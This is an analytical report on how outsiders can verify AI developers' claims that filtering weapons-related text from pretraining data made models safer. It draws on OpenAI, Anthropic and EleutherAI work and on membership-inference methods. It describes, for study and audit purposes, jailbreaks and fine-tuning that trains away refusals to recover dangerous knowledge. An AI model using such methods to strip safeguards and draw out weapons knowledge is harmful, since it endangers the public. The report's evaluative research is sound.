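# Whether checking AI developers' claims about safer pretraining requires outsiders to train models themselves

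## What does a claim about safer pretraining assert, and what would count as checking it?

Companies build a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. Most of the finished system's knowledge, from grammar to organic chemistry, comes from this stage. Post-training then uses shorter rounds of training to turn the raw text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. The best-known safety measures, such as these refusals and separate programs that monitor chats and block dangerous questions and answers, are added during post-training or later.

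Some developers say they also make models safer before training, by removing dangerous text from the data. Some say they tried this and found it inadequate. Outside researchers would like to check both kinds of statement, but they disagree about whether this requires training new models. Part of the difficulty is that a single sentence about safer pretraining can make several claims that need different evidence.

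### What a filter does

Data filtering means removing or masking selected documents or tokens so that the model does not learn from them. The usual target is text that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In the simplest design, a classifier (a small model that sorts text) scores each document for how harmful it looks, and the developer drops those that score above a chosen threshold. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Anthropic that used a classifier to find CBRN text. A stricter threshold catches more weapons text but also removes more harmless material, such as virology lectures.

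*Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 project by EleutherAI, a group that trains and releases open language models, filtered its training data in two steps. Software first searched more than 400 million documents for about 6,000 terms that rarely appear outside writing on biological threats. Documents containing two or more of the terms, roughly one in ten, then went to a classifier for a second check. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters single tokens instead of whole documents.

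Training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. Users can get round refusals with cleverly worded prompts ("jailbreaks"), and anyone who has a copy of the model's weights, the numbers set during training, can train the refusals away. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing methods had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of such adversarial fine-tuning. Developers who filter the training data hope that a model that never learned how to make a bomb will be little use to a bomb-maker, even if it never refuses a request.

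To find out what their filters did, the EleutherAI researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens. They kept the size and settings identical and changed only the data. A training run that differs from another only in the measure being tested is called a comparison run, and it lets researchers attribute a difference between the two models to that measure. Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular points in training. A series of checkpoints shows how a model's abilities grew over one run, but it can't replace a comparison run because every checkpoint comes from training on the same data.

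### Why a filter is harder to inspect than a refusal

Anyone with an account can type a dangerous question and see whether the model refuses it. An output filter is a separate program, so the developer can switch it off temporarily and let testers try the model with and without it. Developers can lift refusals too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists versions of a model with minimal safety measures among the things companies might give an auditor, so that refusals do not interfere with measuring what the model can do.

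A pretraining filter cannot be switched off in a finished model, so a tester can compare the model with an unfiltered version only if somebody paid to train one. Without that comparison, a poor answer about a pathogen has several possible explanations. The model may never have read the relevant papers, or it may have read them and learned in post-training to hold back. The tester may have asked badly, or a model of that size might not have learned the material even without the filter. The training data might help to tell these explanations apart, but developers seldom share it. EleutherAI, writing about third-party evaluation, lists the usual reasons: the privacy of people in the data, the security of the system, and trade secrets.

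### Five claims in one sentence

Suppose a developer writes: "We removed weapons-related text, and the model lost dangerous knowledge but kept its biology."

The opening words describe a procedure in which someone filtered the training data for this model, rather than for an earlier or smaller one. To check that, an outsider needs the filter's code and settings, the logs of the run, and evidence linking those records to the model the company released.

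Readers will also take the sentence to mean that little weapons text remains in the corpus. That does not follow, because a filter can run as designed and still miss much of that text. To check this, an auditor has to examine the filtered data, and random sampling gives only limited assurance. If the auditor reads 3,000 random documents and finds nothing harmful, the result supports (at 95% confidence) only that fewer than about one document in a thousand is harmful. A corpus of 400 million documents could still contain about 400,000 harmful ones. So the auditor also has to search for the worst material, preferably with a different tool from the developer's.

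Another claim is that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge. Testing the model gives direct evidence about this. One common test, WMDP-Bio, has about 1,200 multiple-choice questions on material that serves as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. Low scores are initial evidence, but the tester should also try to elicit the knowledge through varied prompts and further training. The tester should also ask ordinary biology questions to check the claim that the model has kept the rest of its biology knowledge.

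"Lost" and "kept" imply a comparison with the same model trained without the filter. The claim is that the model lacks the knowledge because of the filter and would otherwise have had it. The direct evidence for that is a comparison run without the filter. If there isn't one, the developer may be crediting the filter with the effect of a smaller model, a different mix of data or heavy refusal training. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) describes a more general version of this problem, based on interviews with AI researchers. Without information about how a model was made, researchers could often establish that it had some capability but not why.

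The last claim, which the example sentence only hints at, is about alternatives. A developer who presents a filter as the best available, or who abandons filtering because it removed too much useful biology, is claiming that no better filter was available with an acceptable loss of usefulness. Nobody can test every possible filter, so the evidence would have to come from runs with several serious candidates, at several thresholds, measuring the gain in safety and the loss in usefulness for each. Even then, experiments can't settle what loss is acceptable, because that is a judgement about how much a cancer researcher's convenience weighs against a remote chance of catastrophe.

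### The ladder of access

How much of this an outsider can check depends on the access the developer gives. The lowest level is queries only, where the outsider sends prompts and reads the replies, sometimes with the probabilities the model assigned to each word. The second is fine-tuning and weights, which lets the outsider train the model further, or study or alter its internal workings. The third is training data and records, which covers the corpus, the filter, the logs, the checkpoints, internal reports of experiments, and the staff who can explain them. All of these together make up audit access. The highest level is pretraining access, the ability to have new models trained from scratch to the outsider's own design.

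Published lists of access types tend to leave out the most extensive kind, training a new model from scratch. Bucknall and Trager sort access into sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting, modifying and a "meta" category that holds training data, snapshots and information about the model. Brundage and colleagues give a non-exhaustive table that ranges from query interfaces to board minutes and casual conversations with employees, but has no entry for training from scratch. Both lists do include "model families", sets of related models that differ in some systematic way, such as size or amount of fine-tuning. If a developer has already trained a filtered model and a related unfiltered one, an auditor can compare the two without anyone training another model.

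The more common terms black-box, grey-box and white-box access don't make clear whether an auditor can see the training data. Brundage and colleagues include training data in white-box access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) use the term to mean access to the model's internal representations, all of which an auditor could have without seeing any training documents.

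Goyal and colleagues also show why a ladder is a simplification. They varied three resources separately: how far into a model the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how large a detection tool the auditor could train. More queries and a larger tool mattered more than seeing further into the model for estimating whether a classifier treats two groups alike, but seeing further was decisive for catching a developer who swaps in false responses. None of their three tasks concerned the effect of training data, so the trade-offs they found between these resources do not carry over to filtering. I think the general lesson does carry over, which is that weights are of little use to an auditor who has no computers to run them on.

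### Three things people mean by pretraining access

Outsiders can train models on their own computers, or on public or donated ones. EleutherAI has done this, as has Geodesic Research, a non-profit in Cambridge, England, which uses Isambard, a British public supercomputer with about 5,000 advanced AI chips. The outsiders control everything and can publish everything, but they work at a smaller scale. O'Brien, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance* and now works at Geodesic, recalls that the group's budget limited it to simple models when it pretrained from scratch. He also notes that matching a developer's data exactly is difficult when the data are not public. Few groups attempt this kind of work; in a funding appeal on Manifund, Geodesic called itself the only organisation outside the leading companies in a position to do pretraining safety research openly and at scale. It has since begun to move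 away from full pretraining runs towards adding a late phase of training to other groups' open models, which lets it work with larger and more capable systems.

Pretraining access can also mean that an outsider designs a training run on a developer's cluster. The outsider specifies the filter, the comparison and the tests, and the run uses the developer's corpus, code and machines. This requires permissions that companies normally reserve for employees. The essay *Let's have more partial insiders* lists several, including access to the pretraining data, the training code and dedicated chips, and the right to edit training data. It argues that companies choose to reserve these permissions and could negotiate over them, and that a company can grant some to outsiders without its security collapsing.

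A much narrower arrangement is to retrain short segments of a past run. The developer hands over two neighbouring checkpoints, along with the data and code that supposedly led from one to the other, and a verifier repeats the training to see whether it produces the later checkpoint. The aim is to confirm that the record of the run is genuine and that the developer trained the model as described. This doesn't show what a different filter would have done, because it doesn't produce a new kind of model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists two related problems, verifying training data and "proof of learning", as still unsolved.

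### The two positions

People who want outside training runs argue that neither a finished model nor its documentation can show what the same model would have been like with a different filter. Somebody has to train that other model, and if the developer does it, the developer also decides which filters to try, how much effort to spend on each, which tests to use and when to give up. An auditor could confirm every number in the resulting report and learn nothing about a filter that nobody tried. This worry is strongest when a developer reports that filtering failed, because it may have tested only a crude version, and its report may still discourage others from using a method that works.

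Companies also have reasons to disclose little, such as competition and the risk of copyright suits, which EleutherAI mentions. In 2025, EleutherAI observed that none of the model providers who reported filtering data for safety had described their methods, how much data they removed or the precise effect on the model. Outsiders who train their own models can release the data, code and weights for anyone to attack. They also have no commercial stake in any particular method, as Geodesic says of itself.

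Defenders of audit access can grant most of this and still deny that outsiders must do the training. The developer already has the corpus, the code and the machines, and can train a matched pair of smaller models for a fraction of the cost of its flagship. An outside group with different data and far less computing power would learn mainly about its own models. Outsiders need the power to make the developer run a fair experiment and the means to detect cheating. Brundage and colleagues think verification can confirm claims about how well a safety measure works, and they want auditors to set their own metrics and criteria instead of accepting the company's. An auditor with that authority could demand the missing comparison, fix the tests beforehand and trace the result through logs and checkpoints. Financial auditors already check companies' confidential books without running the business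 a second time. Inspection on the developer's premises would also expose private data and trade secrets to fewer people than copying the corpus to an outside supercomputer.

A pretraining run that an outsider designs for a developer's cluster doesn't fit neatly into either category. It counts as pretraining access because the outsider chooses the experiment, but the developer owns the machines and may have a say over what the outsider can publish.

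## What have developers said about their pretraining safety measures, and what did they leave out?

Developers often say that they ran a filter, but they seldom say what it left in the corpus, how it affected the model or which other filters they tried. Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, complained about this in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (August 2025). She said companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could easily afford to filter their data, "and who knows if they do it". The best evidence she could offer was a few hints from OpenAI.

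### OpenAI's filter for gpt-oss

Those hints concerned GPT-4o, which OpenAI keeps on its own servers, and gpt-oss, a pair of models that OpenAI released on 5 August 2025 for anyone to download. A developer can't recall a downloaded model or block its answers, so what the model learned in pretraining matters more than it would for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the filter in one sentence. OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o. The sentence doesn't explain how the filters recognise a dangerous document, how much they removed, or whether anyone searched the remaining text for what they had missed.

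As a second measure, OpenAI downsampled several biology-related datasets to about half their size, according to a companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025).

Most of OpenAI's paper on gpt-oss is about what an attacker could do with the finished model. OpenAI trained away the refusals of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, then gave it a web browser and trained it further on biology problems, to simulate an attacker with a budget in the millions of dollars. The retrained model still scored below o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on all but one of the in-house biology tests, which helped OpenAI decide to release gpt-oss. Scoring below o3 does not show that the model lacked biological knowledge, and the retrained model beat the human experts on one written test.

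Wallace and colleagues give the filtering itself a single paragraph and a chart. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that scores about the same on general science and mathematics. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology because OpenAI had not downsampled its biology data in the same way. After removing o4-mini's refusals with the same training mixture they had used on gpt-oss, they found that the two models performed roughly equally on the tests. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". O'Brien was almost certainly referring to this result when he later wrote that the encouraging studies were hard to reconcile with "OpenAI's negative results".

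The comparison is weak evidence against filtering. o4-mini is a different model with its own data and training, and OpenAI has not published its size, so this is not a controlled comparison, and the other differences could easily hide a real effect of the downsampling. The comparison also may not test the CBRN filters. The paper states only that o4-mini skipped the downsampling. If o4-mini's data also went through the GPT-4o filters, which seems likely because OpenAI was reusing them, the chart compares two filtered models. Downsampling by half is also a mild treatment, since a fact that appears in a thousand documents would still appear in about five hundred.

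The paper also describes the measure in two different ways. According to the text, OpenAI downsampled "several" biology datasets, but according to the chart's caption, gpt-oss had half as much biology-related data overall. The second would follow from the first only if those datasets made up nearly all of the biology-related data.

Wallace and colleagues drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same result, that an attacker who trained gpt-oss on more biology text might not gain much quickly. That conclusion has the same weakness. OpenAI could have tested both ideas by training its smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, a second time without the filters. By the company's figures, training that model took roughly a tenth of the computing time of the larger one.

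### Anthropic's matched pairs

Five days after the Fortune article, Anthropic published a much fuller account. Chen and colleagues tried six ways of scoring documents, from a plain list of weapons-related names to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, to apply a written definition of harm. They had no labelled documents to test these on, so they had Claude write some by answering weapons questions for the harmful documents and ordinary science questions for the harmless ones. Sonnet scored highest, with an F1 of 0.96. (F1 combines how much of the harmful text a classifier catches with how often its flags are correct; 1 is perfect.) A far smaller model, fine-tuned for the task, scored 0.94. Running Sonnet over a whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so they scanned it with the smaller model.

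Next they trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples. At the threshold they chose, filtering reduced accuracy on weapons-related multiple-choice questions from 33.7 ± 0.4% to 30.8 ± 0.4%. They found no significant loss on general knowledge, chemistry and biology, prose or code, but the mathematics results were noisy.

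Anthropic's headline figure was a 33% reduction, although the scores are only 2.9 points apart. The difference lies in the baseline. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses gets 25%. The unfiltered model beat guessing by 8.7 points and the filtered one by 5.8:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filter therefore removed a third of the model's margin over guessing, or about 9% of its raw score. Subtracting the score expected from guessing is reasonable, because no filter can prevent lucky guesses. But when the starting score is close to chance, this method turns small differences into large percentages and magnifies the uncertainty. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the reduction in the margin could be anything from about 28% to 39%.

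The low starting score is a bigger problem. A model that knew some of the answers and guessed the rest would have to know about 12% of them to score 33.7%, and about 8% to score 30.8%. Anthropic's model knew very little about these weapons without the filter, and slightly less with it. The effect is real, and the paired design makes the filter the likely cause, but the result gives little idea of what the same filter would do to a model that knows most of the answers.

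Chen and colleagues also tried a two-step filter that ran the small classifier first and Sonnet second. Sonnet had scored best on labelled documents, yet the model trained on this filter's output did slightly better on the weapons questions than the model trained with no filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that the documents Claude wrote for the labelled test were too unlike real web pages. An auditor who had seen only the classifier scores would have approved the wrong filter, because the mistake showed up only after a model was trained.

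This is the most comprehensive of the published statements. It describes the procedure, measures the filter's effect by comparison with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, and compares three filters at a range of thresholds. Its evidence is weakest on what remained in the corpus. The researchers read samples of the text that the filter had flagged and agreed that it was harmful, but reading flagged text can't show what the filter missed.

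The post also omits details that would matter to anyone trying to repeat the work. It describes the models only as "medium" size, without the number of weights or training tokens, and doesn't give the share of the corpus that the filter removed or the number of runs behind each score. The researchers chose the filter and the threshold after seeing results on the same questions they report, which probably makes the 33% result look slightly better than it is. They left fine-tuning attacks to future work, and they don't say whether any Claude model that customers use was trained on data that went through this filter.

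### The dispute of 2026

In the first half of 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided against filtering as a defence against chemical and biological weapons. (O'Brien's reply helps to date the post: he calls his August 2025 paper last year's work and hopes to do more in the second half of 2026.)

Wei agreed that a model with nothing dangerous to reveal was appealing. But he wrote that removing only text directly about such weapons had "relatively small effects" on what Anthropic's model could do. He expected the problem to grow as models increasingly look things up instead of relying on memory. Anthropic had tried to filter for this too, but did not get enough assurance. Broader filtering gave mixed results. More research might have improved them, but would probably have meant removing so much biology and chemistry that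 the models became much less useful to scientists, and he was not sure that the reduction in risk was worth it. Anthropic preferred its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen questions and answers and that the company can update when someone finds a new jailbreak. Wei did not rule out filtering in areas where it would interfere with few legitimate uses, such as papers on how developers try to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control.

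The post contains no numbers. Its remarks about narrow and broad filtering describe results that an auditor could in principle confirm from Anthropic's records. Its remarks about tools and how much science would be lost with a better filter are largely forecasts. One reader complained that the phrase "likely would have required" meant Anthropic hadn't tried. The final step, weighing lost science against a lower risk of catastrophe, is a value judgement.

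Several readers asked what had changed since August 2025, when Anthropic had sounded positive. Possibly nothing had, because the same fall of 2.9 points can be seen as large or small. It is a third of the margin over guessing, but a small effect if the question is whether the model could help make a weapon. Wei doesn't identify the runs he had in mind, so they may have been those of Chen and colleagues or later, larger ones.

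O'Brien welcomed the post, but thought that people should see more evidence before changing their minds about filtering in either direction. He asked six questions, and the August 2025 experiment would answer some of them if that is the experiment Wei meant.

| O'Brien's question | What the August 2025 experiment offers |
|---|---|
| How did the loss of dangerous ability compare with the loss of neighbouring knowledge? | A third of the margin over guessing, with no significant loss in ordinary chemistry and biology |
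| Was the filter a simple blocklist or a more careful pipeline? | One fine-tuned classifier; a two-step version failed |
| Did Anthropic try to restore lost knowledge by fine-tuning on safe data? | No answer |
| Did harmless documents on related subjects replace the filtered ones? | Replacements came from a larger pool, on unspecified subjects |
| Were the tests like textbook questions, or practical tasks designed by experts? | Multiple-choice questions for dangerous knowledge |
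| Did Anthropic run the experiments or extrapolate from simpler ones? | It trained the models, at "medium" size |

O'Brien had found that the choice of replacement text matters. When his team replaced flagged documents with extra general biology, most of the damage to harmless knowledge disappeared. A developer who skipped this step could see its model get worse at biology and blame filtering in general rather than its own method. On whether Anthropic did the runs, another participant pointed out that training a model with 6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens costs about $20,000. Expense would not have prevented Anthropic from doing runs of that size.

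The most useful defence of Wei came from a reader who asked what the filter was meant to achieve. According to this reader, Anthropic had filtered some CBRN text from Claude Opus 4's training data, hoping to keep the model below the capability threshold at which the company's policy requires stronger protections, known as ASL-3. The attempt did not clearly succeed. *Deep Ignorance* reports that Anthropic activated those protections because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make CBRN weapons. The reader took Wei to be claiming that no acceptable filter would keep a more capable model with web search below the threshold. A model would have to be far weaker than the best current systems to meet that standard.

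This removes much of the apparent contradiction, because a filter can do what the August 2025 experiment reported and still fall far short of what Wei's colleagues needed. O'Brien's own team had found that filtered models could use dangerous material placed in the prompt, which supports Wei's point about search. A developer could test that point by giving both models in a matched pair a web browser and a realistic task, but neither Wei nor Chen and colleagues report doing so.

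Another participant took the point about search further, arguing that even with a perfect filter, the model could find the dangerous material online. The developer would therefore still need to monitor it or train it not to help, and if those defences worked, there would be little reason to filter. This argument has some force for a model that stays on its developer's servers, but much less for one that anyone can download, since its new owner can switch off monitoring and train away refusals. O'Brien made the same distinction, accepting that people could reasonably disagree about filtering for Claude, which has other safeguards, but finding it more clearly worthwhile for open models. A third reader asked why filtering should have to provide full assurance by itself when nobody asks this of other safeguards.

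Commenters also disagreed about whether filtering would matter less as models improve. One suggested that more capable models would infer the missing facts from what they had read. Another replied that nobody had shown evidence for this. The little public evidence pointed the other way. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, whose first author is affiliated with Anthropic, had reported in January 2026 that its method worked better at larger scales.

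O'Brien suggested a way to avoid depriving scientists of the knowledge that filtering removes. A company could train one model on filtered data and release it to nearly everyone, then train a copy further on the removed text and offer it only to registered biologists. In a newer post, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because two versions of a model with different knowledge would require two separate training runs, at prohibitive cost. O'Brien's proposal needs only one full run and a shorter extension, though someone would have to show that a model learns virology as well when it is added late as when it is included from the start.

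The newer post is also more favorable to filtering than Wei was. AE Studio, an outside firm working with Anthropic, built a model that keeps dangerous knowledge in removable compartments, and used data filtering as the standard to match. The new method matched filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. In a separate test, it resisted attempts to retrain the lost knowledge about as well as filtering did. These tests measured how well models predict text in fields such as virology, not whether they could help someone with a practical task, so Wei could still be right about weapons. But Anthropic has now given the public three different impressions of filtering without publishing a document that compares the results. Anthropic has not used the new method in any Claude model and is unsure whether it ever will.

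### What newer reports disclose

In November 2026 the American company Reflection AI released Beam, the latest large open model, which has 501 billion weights. The safety chapter of its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) opens by listing pretraining data filtering among the company's safety measures. The section on filtering describes the removal of duplicates, personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable material. The company plans to add filters for "individual harms" later. After two years of debate about bioweapons, many readers of the opening list will wrongly assume that the filtering covered weapons.

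Reflection AI deserves some credit for disclosing this, since most developers leave readers to guess. It also tested Beam on a hundred questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. Beam scored 61%, the highest of 13 open models, while more than half of the expert biologists who took parts of the test scored below 31%. The missing filter can't fully explain Beam's score, because all 13 models scored at least 48%, including gpt-oss, which was trained with reused CBRN filters.

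OpenAI's newest disclosures claim a different benefit from pretraining data, a change in how the model acts rather than what it knows. The training data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, has one sentence about filtering, and the only purpose it gives is reducing personal information. The card's opening summary, repeated in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), credits Astra's better behaviour partly to "the composition of our pre-training data" but doesn't describe what OpenAI changed. The accompanying evidence is a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI had also changed how it graded the model during reinforcement learning, so the figure can't show how much of the improvement came from pretraining.

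*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) reviews 55 technical reports on language models and their datasets, and sorts the filtering methods into eight types. The study was about hateful and biased text, so it did not search for weapons filters. For ten models, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, it found no mention of any method for filtering harmful content. Google wrote of Gemini that it removes harmful content according to its policies, but did not describe those policies. Meta's Llama 3 report describes detecting toxic text without removing it, for use at a later stage. The study also found that after an early period of openness, developers kept using the standard documentation forms but filled them with increasingly general descriptions.

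When a developer publishes a filter, outsiders can check what it removes from a corpus by running it on suitable text. In the same study, Stranisci and Hardmeier did this without training a language model. They ran seven published methods on samples of web pages and counted the mentions of different groups of people that each one removed. One word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men.

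The European Union's AI Act has recently forced more disclosure by requiring developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) reports that only four providers had published one in March. The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries, along with 46 models that seem to need one and lack it, including gpt-oss. The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. GPT-6 Astra got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got C+ and C, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Meta's Muse Spark each got C and D+. Pleias, a small French developer, got A+ for both, so it is possible to give a good answer within the required form.

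Even a perfect grade wouldn't show much about weapons filtering, because the form's question is about how the developer removed illegal content, and most of the virology that worries biosecurity experts is legal to publish. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the company's measures "may include" keyword rules and classifiers, without confirming that it used either. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) answers in one sentence that mentions "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". The form ends with an optional box for anything else about the developer's data processing, where OpenAI wrote "N/A" and Anthropic wrote "Not applicable".

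## What can outsiders learn from the finished model alone?

OpenAI described the gpt-oss filter in one sentence, so outsiders who wanted to know whether it worked had to look for its effects in the model. They can examine gpt-oss about as thoroughly as any finished model, because they can download it, query it as often as they like, read the probability it assigns to each word of a text, and train it further.

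### The missing dip

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, looked for signs of data filtering in the biology scores of OpenAI's gpt-oss. He judged the model to be roughly as capable overall as o4-mini or o3, so removing a lot of virology from its training data should have made it worse than them at virology but not at other subjects. In particular, he hoped that a good filter would greatly lower its score on VCT, a test of troubleshooting in virology experiments. He saw no substantial drop on VCT or any other biology test. His best guess was that the filter did very little, but he put the chance of a big effect at about 40%.

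I think Greenblatt was right to remain so doubtful after looking at the results. A dip is the gap between a model's score and the score the same model would have had without the filter. Suppose a filtered model gets 40% on a virology test. If the unfiltered version would have got 41%, the filter did almost nothing, but if it would have got 60%, the filter did a great deal. OpenAI has not published an unfiltered version of gpt-oss, so Greenblatt had to compare gpt-oss with o4-mini and o3 instead. That comparison has the same weaknesses as OpenAI's own comparison with o4-mini.

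The size of the dip also depends on how one measures overall ability. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b beat o4-mini by a wide margin on HealthBench, a set of realistic conversations about health, but averaged 81.3% to o4-mini's 85.2% on general-knowledge questions translated into 14 languages. Suppose the two models tied on virology. Based on HealthBench, one would have expected gpt-oss-120b to win, so the tie would look like an effect of the filter. But the same tie would suggest that the filter had done nothing if one had expected gpt-oss-120b to lose, as it did on the translated questions.

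One reader of Greenblatt's analysis complained that gpt-oss was "very, very benchmaxxed", meaning that its developer had trained it towards well-known tests, and that it fell below o4-mini on unusual or private ones. Greenblatt found this plausible. Such training could mislead an outsider in either direction. If it raised only the general scores, an ordinary weakness in biology would look like the effect of a filter. If it also covered questions like those in the virology test, it could hide a real loss of knowledge.

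The test is also imprecise. Because gpt-oss can't process images, Wallace and colleagues used only the 101 VCT questions that don't need them. With so few questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. A filter that lowered the model's score by five points could easily go unnoticed, even if someone knew exactly what the twin would have scored. VCT also measures skill at getting experiments to work, so a filter could remove text on weapons and leave most of that skill intact.

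### Missing knowledge and hidden knowledge

A low score can also mislead. The released gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI retrained it to simulate what an attacker could do, it scored higher than human experts, who got about 20%. Someone who could only send prompts to the released model might have concluded that it lacked the knowledge because of the filter.

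Anyone who has the weights can run this kind of experiment and measure how quickly the ability comes back. If the model learned the material but was also trained to withhold it, a little training should be enough, because it only has to undo the withholding. The model should also start to answer questions about facts that the new training text never mentions. If the model never learned the material, removing the refusals will produce confident wrong answers, and its score should rise only as the new text supplies the facts. A tester would therefore train the model on half of the topic and test it on the other half.

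OpenAI's own run was not designed to separate the effect of removing refusals from the effect of teaching the model biology, because it did both together. Wallace and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to greater ability. The teaching material included the biology part of WMDP, so that test can't measure what the model knew beforehand. METR (2025), an outside evaluation group, reviewed the run's methods within narrow limits.

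They also say it would be more informative to continue pretraining on the documents that the CBRN filter removed, but they did not do this. A large jump in the scores would suggest that those documents contained something the model lacked. If the scores hardly moved, the model may already have known the material from other sources, or the tests may not have covered it. Outsiders can only approximate this experiment, because they don't know which documents OpenAI removed.

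Even a clean relearning experiment is hard to interpret without a reference model. Suppose a model shows the dangerous knowledge after 300 steps of further training. Whether that is fast depends on the model's size, the training settings and the model's existing knowledge of related biology. A large model with a good knowledge of ordinary virology might learn the dangerous material quickly even if it had never been trained on it. To judge the speed, a tester needs a similar model that is known to have been trained on the material and then trained to refuse, and preferably another that is known not to have been trained on it. EleutherAI had unfiltered models for comparison because it had trained them itself. Without a reference model, only extreme results are clear, such as when a few dozen examples containing no virology restore the knowledge, which shows that the model already had it.

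A tester can also look for knowledge inside the model. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes BioRiskEval, which combines fine-tuning with probing to recover knowledge that a filter supposedly removed from biology models. Probing usually means training a small, simple model to predict an answer from the larger model's internal activity. BioRiskEval's tasks include predicting viruses' genetic sequences and how much disease a virus can cause. A successful probe shows that the model contains useful information, but the model may have inferred it from harmless data, so the probe doesn't show that the filter missed anything.

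### Guessing what the model has read

Instead of asking what the model knows, outsiders can ask whether it read a particular document. Membership inference tries to answer this from the model's reaction to the text. (A document in the training data is called a member.) The simplest version uses the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text x with n tokens:

ℓ(x) = −(1/n) × the sum, over all tokens, of log p(token | the tokens before it)

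Training pushes this number down for the texts in the corpus, so the tester guesses that the model read x if ℓ(x) is below some threshold. The trouble is that some texts are easy to predict anyway. A dull press release that the model has never seen can have a lower loss than a difficult paper that it has. Better tests therefore subtract the target model's loss from that of a reference model that did not read the text:

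reference ratio = ℓ(x) under the reference model − ℓ(x) under the target model

One of the strongest tests, known as LiRA, uses many reference models, some trained with x and some without it. The tester fits a bell curve to the losses in each group and asks which curve better explains the target's loss:

Λ(x) = p_in(ℓ(x)) / p_out(ℓ(x))

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to find out how well these attacks work. They measured AUC, the chance that a random member of the training data gets a higher score than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. In single-pass training with a typical amount of data for each model's size, the best AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million weights. For the largest model, with about a billion weights, it was 0.553. Training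 for ten passes over the data raised the AUC for a 140-million-weight model to 0.797.

Outsiders who can't train reference models are worse at detecting whether a model was trained on a given text. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six less compute-intensive methods on open models with up to 2.8 billion weights. No method was significantly better than chance at distinguishing text a model had been trained on by a certain checkpoint from text used later in its training. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods on models with up to 32 billion weights. The best method's average score was 0.68, which was raised by some mathematics exercises that were very easy to recognise.

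The most revealing experiment gave the tester an almost perfect reference model. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They paired similar documents and inserted one from each pair at random. The institute's original run, which used the same data in the same order without the insertions, served as the reference model. On 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, with the chosen document inserted once, the reference ratio reached an AUC of 0.767. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the documents left out, it identified only 3.8% of those inserted, and a refined version identified 8.8%.

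The test did better in easier cases. It caught 52% of short posts from question-and-answer sites when they were given a separate threshold, and 79% of the scientific papers that the model had been trained on eight times. After ordinary post-training, 89% of the average effect remained. But this test, the best one for a finished model, requires a twin of that model. Nobody outside a company has an exact twin of its model, and making even an approximate one requires a training run, the expense that testing the finished model was supposed to avoid.

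### When the two sets of documents differ

Some earlier papers reported much better results, with AUCs of about 0.8. Many of them compared old documents, which the model could have read, with documents written after its training. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and after 2023. Wang and colleagues report that other researchers gave the same articles to a classifier that only counted words, without using the language model. It identified 94.7% of the old articles while misclassifying 5% of the new ones, so the published tests could have been detecting the age of the writing. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched their own sets, the AUCs changed by as much as 0.42.

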